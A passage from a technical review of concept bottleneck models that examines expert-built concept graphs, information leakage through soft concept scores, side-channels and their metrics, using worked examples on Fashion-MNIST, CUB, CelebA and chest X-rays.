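Rafferty and colleagues used 40,083 pairs of X-rays and reports from the public MIMIC-CXR collection and kept 10% for testing. They compared XpertCausal with a version that learns all 66 links from data and with their earlier non-causal model, XpertXAI, which predicts the labels with a decision tree. All three share the same concept predictor. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a disease above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies.

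| Model | AUROC | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal, expert links | 0.797 | 0.711 | 0.008 |
| Same model, learned links | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI, non-causal | 0.736 | 0.680 | 0.025 |
| Image network without concepts | 0.683 | 0.612 | 0.038 |

The advantage of expert links over learned ones is surprising because the learned version could set 45 links to zero and become XpertCausal, so it should be able to fit the training data at least as well. Overfitting seems an unlikely reason for the gap, given about 32,000 training pairs and only 66 links. The starting values may be the cause, since the learned version began with equal strengths for all links while XpertCausal began with the radiologist's categories. Starting the learned version from the same values, without forbidding any links, would test this. The results have no error bars, so it's unclear how much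 they would vary between training runs.

The comparison with XpertXAI doesn't isolate the effect of causal direction, because a noisy-OR and a decision tree differ in many other ways. A decision tree often gives many patients the same probability, which can lower AUROC and worsen calibration. A better control would be an ordinary linear label predictor restricted to the radiologist's 21 links. If it matched XpertCausal, the choice of links would matter more than their direction.

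XpertXAI also did much better in the paper that introduced it, *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2025), with an F1 score of 0.861, compared with 0.680 in the later paper. The scores aren't directly comparable because the two experiments used different concepts and labels. In the earlier one, some concepts almost repeated the label, such as "effusion" for pleural effusion and "enlarged heart" for cardiomegaly, its medical name.

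Some of this overlap remains in XpertCausal, where "infection" and "pneumonitis" are findings for pneumonia. A program produces both the concept labels and the disease labels by searching the same report for phrases that a radiologist chose. If a phrase counts towards both, the model gets credit for a diagnosis that the concept already contains. If the radiologist who wrote the report missed an effusion, both labels are wrong in the same way and the test can't detect the error. All the models in the table share these labels, so the problem affects their absolute scores more than their ranking.

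Rafferty and colleagues also present the trained links as evidence that XpertCausal agrees with expert knowledge:

| Average strength after training | Strong | Weak | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Learned links | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

Part of this is circular, because XpertCausal's forbidden links are zero by construction and its strong and weak links started from the radiologist's categories. The second row is better evidence because the learned version did not use the radiologist's table. Its average strengths still follow the same order, which suggests that the table fits the data reasonably well.

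The learned version also included links that make no medical sense, such as one of 0.46 from pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, to "unremarkable". Such links may come from the wording of the reports. If a report describes a collapsed lung and an unremarkable heart, a phrase search could mark both concepts as true. The link would then reflect a real pattern in the labels but be medically wrong, and an expert would be right to set it to zero.

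Rafferty and colleagues evaluated the explanations by counting how many of the report's findings appeared among each model's most important concepts. XpertCausal did best when the list of concepts was short, while the learned version was slightly ahead with five concepts. For an X-ray with a mass at the hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung, XpertCausal's top concepts included "mass" and "irregular hilum or mediastinum", and XpertXAI's included "mass" and "opacities". No radiologist has formally rated XpertCausal's explanations yet, and Rafferty and colleagues call such a rating an important next step.

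They also acknowledge that the model covers few findings and diseases, that they haven't tested it on other hospitals' data, and that a single radiologist defined the concepts and the links. They think the last limitation matters less because the findings are standard and a single radiologist normally writes each report. This is a fair defence of the list of findings but a weaker defence of the links, since another radiologist might not agree that a mass weakly suggests an effusion.

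### Links that hold only in context

A mask has one entry for each pair of concept and label, but some links depend on other concepts. A linear label predictor can't count white fur as evidence for an arctic fox in winter and against one in summer. A hidden layer can combine fur colour with season, but the model still has to learn how during training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their fixed signs, which may not hold for every patient when a disorder varies between patients.

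Since Pang and colleagues' work, several medical systems have taken more detailed links from published research and guidelines. *GlaKG* (2026) uses 11 rules to diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the eye. Each rule has a threshold for one measurement and a weight from 1 to 3 for the strength of the evidence, so each link depends on the measured value but not on the patient's other findings. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses a model's predictions together with guideline text to explain how combinations of concepts change the risk. The method still needs costly concept labels.

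Two systems that are not CBMs write the context into the rules. In *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a rule applies only when the patient is in a particular clinical state and a combination of conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not" is true. The same finding can therefore lead to different conclusions in different patients. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026) gives each guideline strong, moderate and weak triggers, and exclusions that cancel the guideline regardless of which triggers are present. A noisy-OR can't express such an exclusion, because in that model one disease can't stop another from causing a finding.

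In both systems, the knowledge comes from expert guidelines, but a language model extracts the rules. The second system includes an audit that traces failures to unsupported concepts or wrongly extracted conditions, and its designers freeze the corrected rules before the final test.

*ShifaMind* (2026) instead learns the context from data. For each concept, the model gathers evidence from a patient's clinical notes and then predicts diagnosis codes from that evidence. The same concept can therefore contribute differently for different patients, but an expert has no table of links to check or correct.

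## Leakage and missing concepts

An expert's links determine which concept scores can affect a label, but they don't limit what information each score carries. Suppose a model usually gives T-shirts a Tops score of 0.97 and shirts 0.85, because shirts look more like coats. Both scores indicate a top, but leakage occurs because a label predictor can use the difference to tell T-shirts from shirts.

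*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an early demonstration in which a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4". Both concepts are false for a 7 and for an 8, so their correct values can't distinguish these digits. But soft scores preserve some of the image's structure, which the label predictor can use. The leakage appeared even with sequential training, so concept scores can leak information when they aren't trained to help predict the label.

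*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from features of a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model stores signs of spread in its score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also erases those signs, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the grade.

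### The 60% ceiling

The eight-concept version of Fashion-MNIST makes leakage easy to detect, because anyone can work out how much accuracy the concepts allow. Four of the ten classes have a narrow concept of their own, but the three tops share one description, and so do the three kinds of shoe. Someone who saw only the true concept values could do no better than name one class from each group of three and be right a third of the time. The ten classes are equally common, so the best possible accuracy is

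4/10 + 3/10 × 1/3 + 3/10 × 1/3 = 60%.

We can also measure this gap in bits. Naming one of ten equally common classes takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. For 60% of the pictures, the concepts only narrow the label to three classes, so 0.6 × log₂ 3 = 0.95 bits are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept set complete if the picture adds almost no information about the label once the true concepts are known. The three season concepts supply the missing bits and raise the ceiling to 100%.

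Kalampalikis and colleagues found that the plain model reaches 91.19% accuracy with the eight concepts, only 1.5 points less than an ordinary network. At least 31 points of that accuracy can't come from what the concepts mean. The researchers confirmed this by replacing more and more of the plain model's concepts with true values. Its accuracy fell until it reached the ceiling, because each correction removed some of the information hidden in the concepts even as it made them more accurate. The stochastic and autoregressive models, which use hard concepts, stayed below the ceiling from the start, at 57.68% and 52.25%.

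### Which part of the expert's structure stops leakage

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage as the accuracy above the ceiling, with negative values set to zero:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best accuracy from true concepts, 0)

They applied this measure to the versions of CREAM with which they had compared sigmoid and softmax, none of which had a side-channel:

| Activation | Masks | Label accuracy | Λ |
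|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Among concepts only | 90.28% | 30.28 |
| Sigmoid | From concepts to labels only | 57.31% | 0 |
| Sigmoid | Both | 57.41% | 0 |
| Softmax | Among concepts only | 67.60% | 7.60 |
| Softmax | From concepts to labels only | 57.32% | 0 |
| Softmax | Both | 57.10% | 0 |

The reduction in leakage came from the label mask. Without it, every label can use all eight scores, and a model can encode the class of a top in scores that should be irrelevant. For example, it could give "Shoes" 0.01 for T-shirts and 0.20 for pullovers. Both values round to "false", so concept accuracy doesn't drop. With the label mask, the score for "T-shirt" can't depend on the "Shoes" score.

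The softmax also helps, because forcing the six narrow scores to sum to 1 leaves less room for hidden differences. But its effect is unreliable. The standard deviation across runs is 7.8 points, slightly more than the average excess, so some runs may have leaked very little and others a great deal.

Kalampalikis and colleagues conclude that relations among concepts help reduce leakage. That seems true of exclusion but not of the concept-concept mask. With sigmoids and only that mask, accuracy was 90.28%, less than a percentage point below the plain model's and well within the variation between runs. The mask doesn't control what the latent blocks contain, so evidence about the class can still reach the concept scores.

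### What a score of zero can hide

Kalampalikis and colleagues describe CREAM as, to their knowledge, the first soft CBM framework free of leakage. Their measure, Λ, can't establish this because it compares only total accuracies. If a model that would otherwise score 60% loses five points through wrong concepts and gains two through leakage, it scores 57%, and Λ is zero despite the leakage.

CREAM's concept errors give a rough idea of how much leakage could be contributing to its 57.10%. About 0.93% of its concept values are wrong. Mistaking one narrow type for another usually makes two of the eight values wrong, so this error rate implies a wrong type in almost 4% of pictures. Some of those pictures would have had the wrong label anyway, so a model without leakage should score roughly one to four points below the ceiling. CREAM scores 2.9 points below it, so large leakage is unlikely, but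 this estimate is too rough to rule out a point or two.

The label mask also leaves a way to leak on a much larger scale. Each of the three tops gets a score that is a straight line in ĉ_Tops, and three lines can each be the highest on a different interval:

| ĉ_Tops | T-shirt: 0 | Pullover: 10ĉ − 7 | Shirt: 20ĉ − 16 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | −1 | −4 | T-shirt |
| 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Pullover |
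| 0.95 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | Shirt |

If the model gives the concept "top" a value of about 0.60 for T-shirts, 0.80 for pullovers and 0.95 for shirts, it can use those values to name all three correctly. Every value rounds to "true", so concept accuracy stays perfect. The explanation "it is a top" is also consistent with the expert's graph, although the decision depends on the exact value.

Joint training could even favor this. With categorical cross-entropy, the three values add an average of 0.26 to the concept loss. With steeper lines, they could reduce the label loss by almost ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the loss from guessing among three classes. CREAM's accuracy shows that training did not find such a solution, perhaps because it needs large weights. The zero in the table is therefore a result of these runs, and the mask does not guarantee it.

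Rounding the concepts does prevent leakage through them when the label mask is in place. If ĉ_Tops is 1 for every top, each of the three labels gets a fixed score, so the same one always scores highest. Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly on this dataset. In versions with a side-channel, it lowered CREAM's label accuracy by 0.28 points with eight concepts and by 1.09 points with eleven.

The evidence also comes from a single dataset. When the concepts are complete, as in CUB, the ceiling is 100% and Λ is zero for any model, no matter how much it leaks. The label masks for CUB and CelebA contain no zeros, so the component that stopped leakage on Fashion-MNIST removes nothing on those two datasets.

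### Measuring leakage in the concept values

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage in the scores themselves. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) compares how much the predicted concept and the true concept each reveal about the label:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to name the label. In the example with three lines, the three levels of ĉ_Tops carry 0.48 bits more about the class than the true concept does, so CTL for Tops is 0.48 / 3.32 = 0.14, regardless of the model's accuracy. Interconcept leakage (ICL) is a similar measure of whether two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than their true values do.

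One of their comparisons shows that accuracy is a poor guide to leakage. They trained two soft CBMs on artificial pictures of 3D shapes, with different weights on the concept loss. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly, so Λ would be zero for each. When they replaced all the predicted concepts with true values, the first model's label accuracy didn't change, but the second's fell by 67 points. CTL and ICL correctly ranked the second model as leakier.

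Both scores were close to zero for hard CBMs. Across eight settings, the correlation between CTL and the accuracy lost after full correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. A loss of accuracy after corrections always indicated leakage, but models that performed well after corrections could still have leakage.

The same experiments support the link between leakage and missing concepts. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 types of model. Using a label predictor too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, because the concept scores then had to encode what the predictor couldn't compute. So when experts combine a sparse label mask with a single linear layer, the mask blocks some routes for leakage, but it also encourages leakage through the remaining links if it makes the label predictor too weak.

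These measures depend on estimating mutual information from samples, which is difficult. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated it with a trained classifier and found that the choice of classifier affected how stable the result was. Their tests were mostly on synthetic data.

A model can also score well on leakage by not using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a plain CBM and 0.002 for an energy-based one, in a single training run. The energy-based model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its label predictions don't depend on extra information hidden in them. CTL can't detect information that bypasses the concepts, as it does in a side-channel.

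### Adding a side-channel

When concepts are missing, a designer can accept the ceiling or supply the missing information by another route. CREAM's side-channel is such a route. The splitter sets aside part of the image network's output, and a small layer turns it into one uninterpreted number per label. The score for "T-shirt" becomes

s = w₁ ĉ_Tops + w₂ z_T-shirt + b,

where z_T-shirt is the side-channel's number for that label. The mask connects each number to its own label only.

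This raises CREAM's accuracy on incomplete Fashion-MNIST from 57.10% to 92.43%, within 0.25 points of an ordinary network, while concept accuracy stays at 99.07%. The plain model reached almost the same label accuracy by distorting its concepts, so the side-channel's main benefit is that users know where the uninterpreted information is. They can see that z_T-shirt is uninterpreted, whereas a leaking score for "Shoes" looks like an ordinary concept.

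The model could easily learn to predict labels from the side-channel alone, because nothing limits what the side-channel's numbers contain. Kalampalikis and colleagues discourage this with dropout, switching off the entire side-channel at random with probability p during training. They used p = 0.9 here, so nine times out of ten the model has to predict from the concepts alone, which pushes it to use them as fully as it can.

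The side-channel's values for Trouser and Dress hardly vary from picture to picture, while those for T-shirt, Shirt and Ankle boot vary a lot. The model therefore uses the side-channel mostly for classes that the concepts can't identify, which is roughly what a designer would want.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that any side-channel undermines interpretability and proposes training the label predictor to imitate an opaque network instead. Imitation may help a weak label predictor, but it can't make up for a missing concept. A T-shirt and a pullover would still have the same true concept values, so any accuracy above 60% would be leakage.

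### Harmless leakage and harmful corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because most real concept sets are incomplete and few people will use an inaccurate model. He calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds a loss that penalizes the model if it still predicts the wrong label when all the concepts are set to their true values.

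He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts and a side-channel of 500 numbers. The model identified species with 73.31% accuracy, compared with 47.61% for a model designed not to leak. On average, 4.31 of its five largest weights for each species matched the non-leaking model's. The overlap between two training runs of the non-leaking model was 4.45. Without the added loss, the overlap with the non-leaking model was only 2.01.

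This is good evidence that the model uses its concepts much as a model without a side-channel does, but weaker evidence that the concepts determine the label, because hundreds of small side-channel weights can together outweigh five large ones.

Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions and still do much worse after a user corrects a concept, because the side-channel keeps its old value. Suppose the side-channel has learned to signal when the model's value for a concept is wrong, and the label predictor reverses the concept whenever it gets that signal. The label is then right before the correction. After the correction, the signal is still on, so the predictor reverses the correct value and gets the label wrong.

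CREAM also keeps its side-channel fixed during corrections, so it could have this problem in principle, although corrections generally helped in the experiments by Kalampalikis and colleagues. Verghese and colleagues propose a further loss that penalises any rise in label error as a user corrects concepts one after another. Combined with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, it made harm from partial corrections much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

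### Concept Channel Importance

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure how much a model relies on its concepts with Concept Channel Importance (CCI). It treats the concepts as one player and the side-channel as another, then divides the credit for the model's predictions using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Let v be the reduction in loss that a set of inputs provides compared with using neither. The credit for the concepts is the average of what they add alone and what they add to the side-channel:

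φ_concepts = ½ v(concepts) + ½ [v(both) − v(side-channel)]

The credit for the side-channel has the same form, and

CCI = φ_concepts / (φ_concepts + φ_side-channel).

If the concepts alone reduce the loss by 1.6, the side-channel alone by 0.6, and both together by 2.0, the concepts get 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 and the side-channel gets 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. CCI is then 0.75.

Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend keeping CCI above 0.5. Above this value, the concepts have more credit than the side-channel by definition, but the derivation doesn't show that the model is interpretable. Suppose the concepts and the side-channel each contain everything needed to predict the label, so the loss falls by 2.0 with either one or with both. Each gets a credit of 1.0 and CCI is 0.5, yet the side-channel could produce every label by itself.

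CREAM's selected models are well above the threshold. The researchers also shuffled the values of one channel among the test pictures and measured how far label accuracy fell:

| Dataset | CCI | Fall when concepts are shuffled | Fall when the side-channel is shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 concepts | 0.80 | 59 points | 35 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, 11 concepts | 0.94 | 72 points | 3 points |
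| CUB | 0.96 | 72 points | 1 point |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 30 points | 1 point |

The side-channel hardly matters on the three datasets in the lower rows. It matters a great deal with eight concepts, mostly because concepts are missing. Even an ideal predictor could not reach a CCI of 1 in that case, because the side-channel must supply 0.95 of the 3.32 bits. Even if the side-channel supplied nothing useful on its own, its share would be half of 0.95 / 3.32, which limits CCI to about 0.86.

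In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) use a stricter test. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of pictures for which the predicted label stays the same when the side-channel no longer depends on the picture. They argue that making a model use its concepts as much as possible is a weaker goal than making it rely less on its side-channel, because a model can use its concepts as much as possible without relying less on its side-channel.

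The two measures differ widely on incomplete Fashion-MNIST. Without the side-channel, at most 60% of the labels can be right unless the concepts leak. The side-channel must therefore change at least 32% of the predictions for the model to reach 92.43% accuracy, which limits the independence score to 0.68, even though CCI is 0.80. Debot and Marra's score is easier to interpret because it measures how often the concepts alone would have given the same answer.

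They also point out that a model with a complete concept set may still need a side-channel, because a linear label predictor can't compute a rule such as "one or the other, but not both" from the concepts alone.

### Removing concepts from CUB

Kalampalikis and colleagues also removed whole groups of concepts from CUB and retrained CREAM. Label accuracy stayed nearly the same with up to 55% of the concepts removed. With p = 0.8, CCI stayed above 0.5 even with about 90% removed, but with p = 0.1 it fell below 0.5 once about 40% were removed.

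They take the stable accuracy as a sign that the side-channel compensates for missing concepts. Another possible explanation is that the concepts are redundant. When Parisini and colleagues removed a significant fraction of CUB's concepts, a classifier given the true values of the rest still identified 83.6% of species, more than CREAM does with all 112 concepts. Training CREAM without its side-channel on the same reduced sets would distinguish between the two explanations.

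Accuracy that doesn't depend on the number of concepts can also be a bad sign. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, keep almost the same accuracy on CUB with 90% of the concepts removed. Parisini and colleagues treat this as evidence that those models rely on leaked information. If CREAM predicts a species equally well with half of its concepts, the other half can't have been essential to its predictions, even if an expert considers them important.

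### Can the side-channel overrule the graph?

The expert's graph still holds for the path through the concepts. "Shoes" has no link to "T-shirt", and adding a side-channel doesn't create one. But z_T-shirt is computed from the whole picture and can contain evidence about shoes, sleeves or anything else. If z_T-shirt is large enough, the model will predict "T-shirt" for a picture whose predicted concepts are "Goods" and "Shoes".

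The shuffling test suggests that this can happen. With eight concepts, CREAM's accuracy after the concepts were shuffled was about 92 − 59 = 33%. If the shuffle gave each picture the concept values of another picture, the narrow type would still be right for

4 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.3² = 22%

of pictures. A model that always chose a class of the type named by its concepts could not exceed that figure. The other 11% of pictures got the right label although their concepts named the wrong type, so the side-channel must have overruled the concepts. This is a rough estimate, because the result varied by about six points between runs and shuffling produces combinations that the model never saw in training. On ordinary pictures, the two channels will rarely disagree so sharply.

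A model with a CCI just above 0.5 could therefore ignore the expert's graph whenever its side-channel disagreed. Raising the threshold would make this less common but wouldn't prevent it. The conditional softmax used for hierarchies would, if the side-channel could only divide the probability of Tops among its three classes:

P(T-shirt) = P(Tops) × P(T-shirt | Tops, side-channel)

With this formula, a T-shirt could never be more probable than a top, whatever the side-channel contained. The choice among the three tops would remain uninterpreted, but the expert's concepts would determine everything above it.

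## Limits of hand-built structure

The methods described so far assume that someone can supply a graph worth enforcing. Often one person or research team has drawn the graph without checking it with other experts, and a model's accuracy is weak evidence of whether the graph is correct.

### Where published graphs come from

The clothing graph is the best sourced of CREAM's three graphs. It adapts a hierarchy that Seo and Shin published in 2019 for classifying fashion images, though Kalampalikis and colleagues added the season concepts themselves.

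The bird graph's designers sorted CUB's attributes into five types (shape, colour, length, pattern and size) and assumed that attributes of the same type inform one another across body parts. A brown wing can therefore affect the score for a brown tail. Most of these links are harmless because a mask allows an influence without requiring one. The missing links are more questionable. For example, the graph doesn't link patterns to colours, even though a spotted wing has at least two colours.

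For CelebA, Kalampalikis and colleagues describe their seven concepts as the most correlated ones and give no source for the links among them. One arrow runs from "High Cheekbones" to "Narrow Eyes" but not back. Smiling, the label here, raises the cheeks and narrows the eyes, so a causal graph would probably have arrows from the label to both concepts. They say they use causality only as a guiding analogy, so the arrow isn't an error by their own standard, but a reader who reads the arrows as knowledge about faces would be misled.

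### The cost of asking

K concepts form K(K − 1) directed pairs, so an expert who answers one question per pair would answer 56 for the eight garment concepts and 12,432 for the 112 bird concepts. At ten seconds per answer, an ornithologist would need about 35 hours for the bird concepts and another 62 hours for the 22,400 possible links from concepts to species.

A designer can answer many of these questions at once. CREAM's bird graph uses five types and a single rule to cover all 12,432 pairs. A more careful designer could ask about whole attributes, such as whether wing colour is relevant to tail colour. The 27 attributes form 702 directed pairs, and answering for all of them would take about two hours. But each answer would then apply to every pair of values, including pairs for which it is wrong.

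The graph also takes little work compared with the concept labels that a CBM needs anyway. CUB's crowdworkers gave about 3.7 million yes-or-no answers (312 for each of 11,788 photographs). XpertCausal's radiologist filled in a table of 66 cells, while the model's 40,083 X-rays needed 440,913 concept labels. Rafferty and colleagues call such labels expensive and hard to scale when radiologists provide them, so they used a program instead. But a graph still needs a specialist, whereas almost anyone can label the colour of a wing.

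Kalampalikis and colleagues offer several replies to the objection about the effort of building a graph by hand. A designer can reuse a graph for other tasks, and annotators can use it to rule out impossible combinations of concepts as they work. If the expert knows only some of the relations, the designer can connect all the remaining concepts in both directions and use training to learn how they are related.

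Relations among concepts carry over well to new tasks, since a top is clothing whatever the label is, but links from concepts to labels usually have to be redrawn. Leaving unknown links open is sensible among concepts but riskier between concepts and labels, because closed links to labels stopped leakage on Fashion-MNIST.

### When experts disagree

XpertCausal's table came from one radiologist, and Pang and colleagues' importance ratings came from one pathologist, so neither project can show how much a second expert would have agreed.

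The percentage of cells on which two experts match can overstate their agreement, because most cells in such a table are empty. Suppose two radiologists each draw 21 links in the 66 cells and have 15 of them in common. They match on 54 cells, or 82%, but two people who each placed 21 links at random would match on 57% on average. Of the 27 links that at least one radiologist drew, both drew only 56%.

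A designer then must choose between the 15 shared links and all 27. The larger set is usually safer for a mask among concepts, since training can't restore a link that the mask removed. The choice is harder for links from concepts to labels, because with soft concepts every extra link is another possible route for leakage. The designer could also use the disagreement to set initial link strengths. XpertCausal already distinguishes strong links from weak ones, so a link that only one expert drew could start as weak.

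Another way to settle such questions, which Kalampalikis and colleagues suggest, is to train the same model with each candidate graph and compare the results. This works only if a better graph produces visibly better results.

### Accuracy can't identify the right graph

They tried one such comparison on CelebA. They replaced their own graph with one that an algorithm had discovered in the data and kept all the other settings. The first two rows of this table show the result, and the other two show models that use no expert graph:

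| Model | Links among concepts | Label accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREAM | The designers' graph | 80.92% | 0.55 |
| CREAM | A discovered graph | 79.56% | 2.19 |
| Plain CBM with a side-channel | None | 79.55% | 0.24 |
| Autoregressive model | Each concept may depend on all earlier ones | 81.40% | 0.46 |

The designers' graph scores 1.36 points higher than the discovered one. With five runs of each, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about one point, so this is weak evidence that the designers' graph is better. A gap of this size would need about eleven runs of each graph to be convincing. Kalampalikis and colleagues had also tuned the settings for the designers' graph, which gave it an advantage.

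The other rows make accuracy look even less informative. The discovered graph did no better than having no links, and the autoregressive model, which needs only an order for the concepts, did at least as well as the designers' graph. These models differ in other ways too, but a designer could not tell from the four accuracies alone which links are real.

A more direct test would train CREAM on a graph that everybody knows to be wrong. Kalampalikis and colleagues don't report one, but the garment taxonomy is simple enough to work out what could happen. Suppose a careless expert exchanges two links, so that "Trouser" depends only on the concept Dresses and "Dress" depends only on the concept Bottoms. There is no side-channel, and every concept value is correct. Training could still find these scores:

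| Picture | Trouser: −4 × Dresses | Dress: −4 × Bottoms | Coat: 8 × Outers − 6 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers | 0 | −4 | −6 | Trouser |
| Dress | −4 | 0 | −6 | Dress |
| Coat | 0 | 0 | 2 | Coat |

Every prediction in the table is correct. If the remaining classes have scores like the one for "Coat", the model can still reach the 60% ceiling of the eight-concept dataset. It recognises trousers by elimination, because nothing in the picture counts as a dress. The wrong links can't be detected from the accuracy, but they are visible in the weights, which are negative where an expert would expect positive ones. A sign constraint would therefore reveal the mistake.

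A larger mistake would lower the accuracy. Suppose "Trouser" depends on Dresses, "Dress" on Outers and "Coat" on Bottoms. In a picture of trousers, Dresses and Outers are both false, so "Trouser" must have a higher baseline score than "Dress", where a class's baseline is its score when the concept it depends on is false. Pictures of dresses require "Dress" to have a higher baseline than "Coat", and pictures of coats require "Coat" to have a higher baseline than "Trouser". These requirements can't all be met, so the model must get one of these three classes wrong. Since there are ten classes in total, the accuracy ceiling falls from 60% to 50%. A side-channel could hide even this loss by identifying the missing class from the picture.

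High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a graph is right. Low accuracy is better evidence that something is wrong, at least without a side-channel, but it doesn't show which link to fix.

### Given and discovered graphs

If experts are expensive and may be wrong, a designer could let an algorithm find the graph. Kalampalikis and colleagues tested the causal concept graph model with a given graph and with a discovered one:

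| Label accuracy (standard deviation) | Given graph | Discovered graph |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 8 concepts | 90.67% (0.21) | 68.81% (14.65) |
| Fashion-MNIST, 11 concepts | 90.33% (0.19) | 67.92% (7.37) |
| CelebA | 81.51% (1.36) | 81.70% (0.83) |

On clothing, the discovered graphs lost more than 20 points, and their results varied widely between runs. Concept accuracy also fell, from 97.72% to 90.48% with eleven concepts. On faces, the two kinds of graph performed equally well.

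One possible explanation is how regular the clothing data are. A discovery algorithm looks for dependence between two variables that remains after accounting for other variables. In Fashion-MNIST, every class has one fixed set of concept values, so knowing the class determines every concept and leaves no dependence among them. Very different graphs can then fit the data equally well. Smiling faces differ from one another in their eyebrows and cheeks, which gives the algorithm more variation to use.

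If this is right, discovery fails where the expert's task is easiest, since anyone can write down a taxonomy of garments. On faces, where the correct links are much less obvious, the given graph gave no advantage. XpertCausal is a partial exception because the radiologist's links did better than links learned from the data, though different starting values may explain the difference.

Relative to a plain CBM, discovery with eleven concepts also raised the model's memory use from about 41 times to about 1,139 times, and its training time from about 8 times to about 20 times.

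### Graph CBMs

Xu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models*, learn the links between concepts more simply, without looking for causes. Their Graph CBM uses the same matrix of link strengths for every picture, with a row and a column for each concept. The matrix starts with random values, and training adjusts it along with the other weights. One penalty pushes weak links towards zero. Another part of the loss is lower when the concept scores, after passing through the graph, still match the picture they came from.

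The graph changes the concept scores by mixing each one with those of its neighbours. Take two concepts, "whiskers" and "tail", with a link of strength 0.5. Each concept also has a link of strength 1 to itself, and the model divides by the total of 1.5. If the scores are 0.1 for whiskers and 0.2 for a tail, the new score for a tail is

(0.5 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.17,

before a final activation function. If a user corrects "whiskers" to 1, the new score for a tail rises to 0.47, so the correction spreads. But the mixing works both ways. The corrected concept now draws on the low score for a tail and falls from 1 to 0.73 before it reaches the label predictor. The full model uses three such layers, each with its own matrix.

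Adding the graph to a post-hoc CBM raised label accuracy on all five datasets in the main comparison, from 74.69% to 77.95% on CUB, from 79.01% to 89.25% on a set of flower photographs, and by less than a point on the other three. When Xu and colleagues added the graph to a plain CBM trained with concept labels, label accuracy on CUB rose from 78.45% to 80.03%, but concept AUROC fell from 70.40% to 68.33%. Concept AUROC also fell slightly on the animal and chest X-ray datasets. Xu and colleagues say they designed the graph to improve labels and corrections rather than concept predictions, but the drop matters to someone who wants to read the concepts.

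They also replaced the learned graph with 50 pairs of highly correlated bird concepts listed by ChatGPT. The model with these links reached 77.69% on CUB, compared with 77.14% for the learned links, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. ChatGPT's list takes almost no effort to collect, and it covers only one in 400 of the about 19,900 pairs that roughly 200 concepts can form.

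Xu and colleagues call ChatGPT's list a "ground-truth" graph, but an expert on birds would need to check the list to justify that name. As with CelebA, the result mainly shows that two different graphs can give the same accuracy. A useful control would be a graph of 50 random links, similar to the random importance ratings that Pang and colleagues used. If the random links also reached 77%, the content of ChatGPT's list would not matter for accuracy.

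The learned graph has its own problems as a source of knowledge. According to Xu and colleagues, ChatGPT mostly linked concepts with an obvious similarity, such as the same colour or body part, while training also found less obvious links, such as the one between "a loud, harsh cry" and "a raucous call". Both phrases describe nearly the same sound, which a photograph cannot show.

Kalampalikis and colleagues also propose, as future work, using language models either to guide a graph-discovery algorithm or to extract relations directly from written knowledge. This would suit subjects with good textbooks and guidelines. An expert would then review a draft, which takes less time than starting with an empty table but may make her less likely to notice a missing link.

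### Cycles

Some methods can't use a graph that an expert can easily draw. CREAM's bird graph has many mutual links, such as those between a yellow crown and a yellow primary colour, and each linked pair forms a cycle. The causally reliable CBM of De Felice and colleagues doesn't allow cycles, so Kalampalikis and colleagues couldn't test it with this graph.

A designer can remove the cycles by ordering the concepts and keeping only the links from earlier concepts to later ones. With 112 concepts, this allows at most 6,216 links. But evidence and corrections can then pass only in that direction.

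CREAM avoids the choice by computing every concept from latent blocks, and a Graph CBM avoids it by mixing all the scores at once. But CREAM's mutual links may have little effect. On Fashion-MNIST, where all the arrows run one way, the latent blocks for Goods, Shoes and Accessories are strongly correlated, and this pattern depends on the mask among the concepts. On CUB, by contrast, Kalampalikis and colleagues found no particular pattern in the blocks.

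### A different rule for each picture

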